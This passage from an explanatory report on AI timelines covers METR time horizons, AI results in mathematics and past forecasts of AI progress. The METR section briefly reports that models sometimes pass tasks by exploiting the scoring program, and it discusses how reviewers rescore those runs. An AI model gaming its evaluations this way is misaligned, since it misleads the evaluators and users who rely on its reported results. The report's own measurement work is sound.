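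3. Staff choose a scaffold for the model by trying it on a small separate set of tasks.
4. The model attempts every task in the main set six times, and a program scores the results.
5. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and change their scores.
6. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the model should succeed 50% or 80% of the time.

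The curve has the form

p(t) = σ(β × log₂(H/t))

where

- p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours;
- H is the 50% time horizon;
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer;
- σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with σ(0) = 50%.

Suppose H is 16 hours and β is 0.69. Each doubling of task length then halves the odds of success. The model succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours. A smaller β would widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

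A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's success rate at that length is about 50% on average, but it varies between tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

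### The series and its doubling time

Most of the values in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The GPT-2 figure comes from the blog emptysqua.re, which reviewed METR's paper. The last value comes from a report in The Information, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
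|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR has changed its tasks several times, so its estimates aren't strictly comparable. METR (2026) reported that enlarging the suite in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Those changes alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated the figures for recent models.

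The original paper put the doubling time at seven months, based on models released since 2019. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from about three months to a little over four. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, puts it at 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. METR's latest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), imply a doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

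Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated the same rate from the January data and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. Reinforcement learning now uses more than half, and the November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

The early extrapolations were too cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best model of September 2026 would have managed tasks of about five and a half hours. Astra's horizon of a working week is about seven times that. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, which was a fair reading of the slower trend.

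### From three hours to a month

80,000 Hours extrapolates the 80% horizon rather than the 50% horizon, since a worker who fails half the time is of limited use. It puts the 80% horizon at three hours in September 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 56 times as long, which is 5.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month 23 months later, in August 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours would take another 3.6 doublings, or 14 months.

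| Doubling time | 80% horizon of a month | 80% horizon of a year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2028 | end of 2028 |
| 3.6 months | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| 4 months | August 2028 | November 2029 |
| 7 months | early 2030 | March 2032 |

The projected date depends less on the starting point than on the doubling time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of four hours at 80% success. Starting from four hours instead of three brings the date forward by less than two months. At 50% success, Astra is two doublings short of a month and would reach it by the middle of 2027.

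80,000 Hours thinks that a model that can finish 80% of tasks that take people a month might be close to a human machine-learning engineer in productivity, and that companies could run millions of copies. It also suggests the trend could speed up, because a model that can manage a month-long project may already have the skills needed for a year-long one. METR hasn't seen such an acceleration. Its original paper compared a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two.

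The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a partial check. Naam reports that the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five-point gain on the index among the models METR has tested. The best score rises by about 15 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. The five-point relationship comes from METR's own results, so the check can only confirm that models have kept improving at a similar rate on other benchmarks.

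AISI's cyber tests are more independent. Recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its own hacking tasks.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if its suite includes enough tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it had too few. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR began warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. People had completed only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks in timed attempts, so most of those tasks' lengths were estimates.

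The November update added much longer tasks, which should narrow the intervals. But timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, so the human times for the longest tasks will probably remain the least certain.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The rules for these attempts could also distort the results. According to emptysqua.re, METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. It counted anyone who ran out of time as a failure and left them out of the average, which made hard tasks look shorter than they were.

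*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much this matters. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

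This is a good answer to much of Witkin's objection, at least about dates. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date for month-long tasks by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

The result also depends on how evaluators treat cheating. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, and reviewers decide that a quarter of those passes exploited the scoring program. If those passes count as failures, the success rate drops to 45%. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the 50% horizon then falls from 24 hours to 13. Counting exploits as failures makes sense for predicting useful work, because a customer can't use a program that only fools a test. But it may understate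 what the model could do if the exploit were unavailable, and reviewers will sometimes disagree about which runs used an exploit.

### Whether length measures difficulty

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject measuring difficulty by human time, because some tasks that are quick for a person are hard for a model, and vice versa. They also dislike the 50% success standard and think METR's publicity dropped the qualifications in its paper.

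OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides evidence for the point about difficulty. On research tasks inside the company, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running models. The kind of task can therefore be a better predictor of success than its length. Length still predicts success on average, which is all that METR's curve requires, but the average depends on the mix of tasks. As for the 50% standard, METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

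AI may start much further back in other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, with rougher data. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The current gap matters far less than whether all fields keep the same pace. A field in which AI's horizon is a hundredth as long is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months each, so if every field kept the same pace, AI would reach month-long tasks in that field in late 2030.

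### Tasks that come with a full specification

The payments task has a 3,000-word specification. In most jobs, nobody writes such a specification, and much of the work is finding out what it should contain. METR's tasks need clear instructions so that the comparison between people and AI is fair, and clear criteria so that a program can score the results. Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledged, including that the tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely penalise mistakes.

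METR accepts most of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In defence of the trend, 80,000 Hours points out that success on the messier tasks in METR's suite has been improving at a similar rate.

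The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

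People who believe in an overhang can answer that these models lacked an employee's knowledge of the organisation, which better integration would provide. That may well be true of Epoch AI's tasks, but it is a less convincing explanation for poor philosophical judgement, which depends little on such knowledge.

### Horizons on real research work

Agents inside AI companies have access to the code and the tools, but their horizons are still far shorter than those METR measures. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's real research tasks, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. He says the capabilities index would predict 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, since an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors.

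If horizons on real work doubled every four months, the gap would delay the date from METR's suite by only about 15 months. Growing from 16 minutes to a month takes 9.3 doublings, which would end in late 2029. Naam's more serious claim is that the real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The last two columns come from fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, treating the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

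| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

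At five months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a month in the first half of 2029. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it did between March and October, it wouldn't reach a month until about 2041. The 2041 date deserves little trust because it comes from only two points on each curve, both well above 16 minutes. Researchers may also have given agents harder short tasks as they came to rely on them. But a forecast that AI will replace an engineer by 2028 depends on the 80% horizon on real work starting to grow at roughly METR's rate.

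## Expert-level results in mathematics and science

Between March and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks barely changed. In the same months, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. People who expect transformative AI soon cite these results as evidence for sufficiency. They argue that a system that can do some of the hardest intellectual work must be close to doing the rest. How well the results support this depends on how many attempts failed and how much help the systems had from people, and companies have often disclosed neither.

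### From contest problems to FrontierMath

Models first improved on problems with known answers, such as those in the AIME competition, where o1 far outscored GPT-4o. The best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, reached 53% by the end of 2025, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older tests could no longer separate the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped design the problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by spending a few weeks on a small research project and condensing the result into one question. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI describes this history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6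 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

Under the rules of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason and run Python code on each question, but it must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. A program checks the answer, which is often a whole number or a formula. The model doesn't have to give a proof, so it can guess part of the argument and still get the point if its answer is correct.

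Most of the scores in this table come from QbitAI. The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro score from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
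| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original set. Some of the increase from 38% to 83% may therefore come from these changes to the test.

Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. It also solved the last problem that no model had previously solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

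OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. If its models had trained on those 28, they should have done better on them. Instead, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest cheating.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

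The writers of Tier 4 problems already know the answers. Evidence about unsolved problems is harder to interpret, because companies announce successes but not failures. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, made this complaint in a 2026 lecture and added that outsiders rarely learn how much compute or human guidance a result took. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure the success rate on such problems.

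Thomas Bloom runs a catalogue of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of compute and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so that software can check every step.

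GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, and it settled three more, each for more than $300. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

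The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary research. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem, with an 18-page written proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written proof could cite.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of those solutions to OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI did not control the budget or human help behind that release, so the 17 is not comparable to Astra's 2. But it does show that many of the problems Astra failed on were within reach of some system two months later.

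Bloom says many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, with solutions that only modified well-known techniques. But he calls the solution of three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed.

Some of the ability may also have existed before anyone looked for it, so an announcement can come later than the date when models could first do the work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays an observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces.

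### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, before 2026.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra showed that the equations can break down. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours of the project's start. Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years. OpenAI executives put the cost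 in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI's staff also steered the project. They began after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about related work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. When the agents solved a simpler fluid problem, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups of agents.

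By late November there were three more claims of comparable weight.

| Claim | Announced | Outside checks reported by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force (OpenAI) | 8 September | A Cambridge-led team thinks the Lean proof is sound but found that it doesn't match the written paper |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the Lean version |
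| Navier–Stokes without an external force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | None |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Independent mathematicians ran the code through several Lean checkers |

Anders Hansen, who led the Cambridge study, thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Clay Institute won't consider a prize until a solution has survived at least two years of scrutiny after publication, and OpenAI does not plan to claim one, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

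The Yang–Mills result solves only half of a Millennium problem. It gives a rigorous mathematical basis to a theory that physicists already use, but leaves open the mass gap, the claim that the theory predicts no massless particles. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five physicists checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

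If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the count of prime numbers strays as little as possible from the standard estimate, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Alpöge released a proof written in 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the steps could be wrong only if several checking programs all had unnoticed bugs.

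Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written at the top of the file. A person still has to check that this statement matches the real problem. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) appeared, nobody outside the two teams had reported doing so for either November proof. The Navier–Stokes proof also depended on a numerical certificate that its team had not released. Even so, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98% or 99% confident in the Riemann proof.

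### What the proofs rule out

Once o1 could answer new PhD-level science questions, 80,000 Hours thought sceptics' old claim that language models only repeat their training data was untenable. A sceptic could still suspect that something similar to those questions was online, but the Erdős results leave much less room for doubt. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, and the training data of the models Epoch AI tested ended by June, so the models could not have copied the solutions.

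They could still have combined known techniques in a new order. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no such groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a solution to that part is far off.

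The Navier–Stokes problem was also close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved.

The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of originality. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value it partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. But Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he cannot yet fully explain. Until mathematicians have worked through the proof, they won't know whether it contains the sort of idea Tao described.

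How much a person contributed can also be impossible to determine afterwards. Epoch AI keeps another list of unsolved problems, for which a program can check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) describes one that people solved with AI, where an author said that separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible. In September 2026, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

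### From proofs to general ability

The case for imminent general ability draws on three observations. First, people long believed that research mathematics required insight, so a system that can do it seems to have the ability that earlier AI lacked. Second, progress was fast. In July 2025 models had solved almost none of Tier 4, and ten months later a model settled the unit distance conjecture. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Third, the same models improved at other work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work as well as mathematics.

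The last observation holds up fairly well on benchmarks. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If the two scales are comparable, the six-point gap between Astra's scores is about five months of progress at the recent pace, which is not a large imbalance. But the index covers only work that evaluators can score. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it expects of employees.

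Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because proofs are easy to check. Spending more on compute makes a rare success dependable only where someone can recognise the success. If each attempt at a problem has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A mathematician can then use the Lean proof checker to find any valid proof among them. An education ministry with 10,000 plans for reforming its schools, one of them excellent, has no such checker and would probably pick a bad plan.

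Some of the mathematical results do not depend on many tries. Astra settled one of the Erdős problems in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but it settled the other three in only four of ten attempts combined. So a model can be reliable on a problem well within its ability, even one that no person had solved, and inconsistent on a slightly harder one.

Experimental science suits AI less well than mathematics does. A biologist can test a proposed drug only by running experiments, and 10,000 agents can't make cells grow faster. AI's strongest science scores, such as those on GPQA, are on exam questions with known answers. Even the Yang–Mills proof is a mathematical result about physics, and Witten doubts that it will change how physicists work.

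Success on these tests has not yet led to the automation of many jobs either. Todd notes that AI had not greatly affected GDP or employment by October 2026, as he and most forecasters had expected. This is weak evidence against rapid change later, since the most impressive proofs were only weeks old and employers take time to adopt new tools. But mathematics already shows why solving the hardest problems doesn't automate a whole profession. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult for people to gain any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Finding a proof used to be the slow part of the work, and now mathematicians must also work out what the proofs mean.

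The results should shorten the timeline of anyone who thought that AI needed a fundamentally new method before it could do original research, though they do not imply a particular date for transformative AI. They should matter less to someone who thinks the main obstacle is work whose results are slow or expensive to judge. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

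AI research varies in how easily its results can be checked. 80,000 Hours points out that the field has much in common with coding and mathematics, where models are strongest. A researcher can check a faster training algorithm by running it, but may need months and a large share of a company's chips to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

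## Predicted limits and what happened to them

The mathematical results of 2026 came decades earlier than most AI researchers had expected. People who expect short timelines see this as the latest in a series of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Since 2022, experts have repeatedly predicted that progress was about to stop, or that language models would never do some particular thing, but progress has continued. This record supports the continuation premise, though some of the predictions were partly right.

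### Common sense and the wall of 2022

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because he believed no text explained this. 80,000 Hours reports that within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and that GPT-4 answered it easily.

LeCun gave his reasons in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*. Babies learn how objects behave by watching the world, long before they can do much in it. This background knowledge lets a teenager learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a simulated driver might need millions. He thought the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. GPT-4's answer disproves his claim about what text can teach, but it is weaker evidence against his broader theory, since predicting in words what happens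 on a table is much easier than driving a car.

Gary Marcus made a wider claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He argued that scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, not whether it understands them, and that they might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He said models larger than GPT-3 were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

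Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued that larger language models were starting to falter on measures such as reasoning and truthfulness, and that deep learning could not be trusted when the stakes are high. GPT-4 was released a year later and was much better at reasoning. Part of the faltering probably came from poor training choices, since Hoffmann and colleagues showed weeks after the essay that developers had been making models too large for their training data. Marcus's complaint about trustworthiness has held up better, because reliability is still one of the main weaknesses of AI agents.

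Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, a claim nobody can test yet. But the essay also suggested that deep learning might already be near a point of diminishing returns. He had written in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning* that the field "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. These warnings are almost impossible to score because they came with no date or measure. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he stands by his underlying objection, which he made in 2019, that language models don't represent robust models of how events unfold.

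### Running out of text

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI projected that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026, because training sets were growing much faster than people write. In 2024 they revised the forecast to between 2026 and 2032 for all public text written by people.

Developers have since found a partial substitute in distillation, which trains a model on an earlier model's correct solutions. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data problem. It considers these solutions better training data than most internet text because they include the whole chain of reasoning and are known to be correct.

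The substitute works best where a program can check the answers, so it helps less in law or business. Pretraining runs have also grown more slowly than forecasters expected in 2022, which has postponed the shortage. The supply of human text may still limit pretraining, but it has not stopped progress so far.

### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, as saying that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Many people concluded that AI progress was stalling.

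The reporting was mostly accurate about the trouble with one method, but readers took it to mean that the whole field was in trouble. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which disappointed many users, and then used less training compute for GPT-5. But OpenAI had released an early version of o1 two months before the reports, and in December it announced that o3 had solved 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved about 2%. 80,000 Hours points out that the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story about GPT-5 on the same day, although reasoning models had made GPT-5 less important.

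### GPT-5 and the year of agents

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it was exactly on the existing trend in capabilities but the public saw it as a massive flop. The name probably led people to expect a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but users were comparing it with o3, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier.

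By October 2025, many people in the industry believed that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually or had a new design. OpenAI had called 2025 the "year of agents", and commentators mocked the phrase. Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" that month but changed his mind within two months. Claude Opus 4.5 had impressed him, as it did tens of thousands of other programmers. Wiblin was then finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, which he later called perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

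As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He argues that more data and compute made mistakes rarer, until programmers could hand over a well-specified task to AI faster than they could do it themselves.

Small gains in reliability can make an agent's progress seem sudden. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which might take 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. A critic who tests the first agent will rightly call it useless, but may not realise how close it is to being useful. The second agent would finish a 200-step task only 13% of the time, so the same criticism may be correct for longer work.

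### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasts with a number and a date are easier to check than warnings that AI progress will stall. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In October 2026, Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened.

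| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
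| Year AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | 2026, if the Navier–Stokes proof holds |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. His forecast of six hours for the 80% horizon may turn out to be about right. The horizon was still about three hours in September, and at one doubling every four months it would reach six in January 2027.

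The most inaccurate forecast was the one for mathematics, which came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Other forecasts missed by smaller margins than those in Todd's table. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They were about 13 points too low for a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking.

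Underestimates were also common before reasoning models existed. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted future scores on MMLU, the mathematics test MATH and the reading test QuALITY. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that models scored much higher than forecasters expected, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

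Several of the forecasts in Todd's table were too low for the same reason. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected this at the end of 2025. But his caution about AI's effect on the economy has been right so far.

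### The track-record argument

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* gave an early version of the argument from these failures. Critics find simple tasks that the current model fails and say they require true intelligence. A bigger model then succeeds, and the critics find slightly harder tasks. In January 2020, for example, Marcus showed that GPT-2 couldn't add one trophy to two trophies. The argument is that if this has happened many times, the weaknesses critics point to today will probably disappear too.

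Failed predictions are weak evidence about the future unless we know why they failed. 80,000 Hours suggests they failed because researchers can tell when one driver of progress is reaching diminishing returns, so they look for another. It thinks researchers have found a new driver every year or two, such as reasoning models when pretraining slowed, and a more fundamental advance like the Transformer about every ten years. It expects them to find at least one more driver by 2030, as long as compute and research talent keep growing.

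This is a better argument than counting failed predictions, but the evidence for it is thin because it rests on only a few drivers. Researchers' efforts alone didn't produce reasoning models, since pretraining first had to make models accurate enough for the method to work. The next driver may likewise become available when models are good enough, but nobody can say when that will be. 80,000 Hours also expects growth in compute and the research workforce to slow around 2030, which would weaken the proposed cause by leaving researchers with fewer resources for finding a replacement.

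### Optimists' failed predictions

Many optimistic predictions have failed too. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said at a conference that medical schools should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote in Nautilus that AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist. One reason was that the systems relied almost entirely on images and barely used patients' written histories. IBM's Watson, once promoted as a revolution in medicine, was eventually sold off in parts.

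Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so self-driving did work, but much later than the industry promised. Cars have to handle rare situations safely, and Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road.

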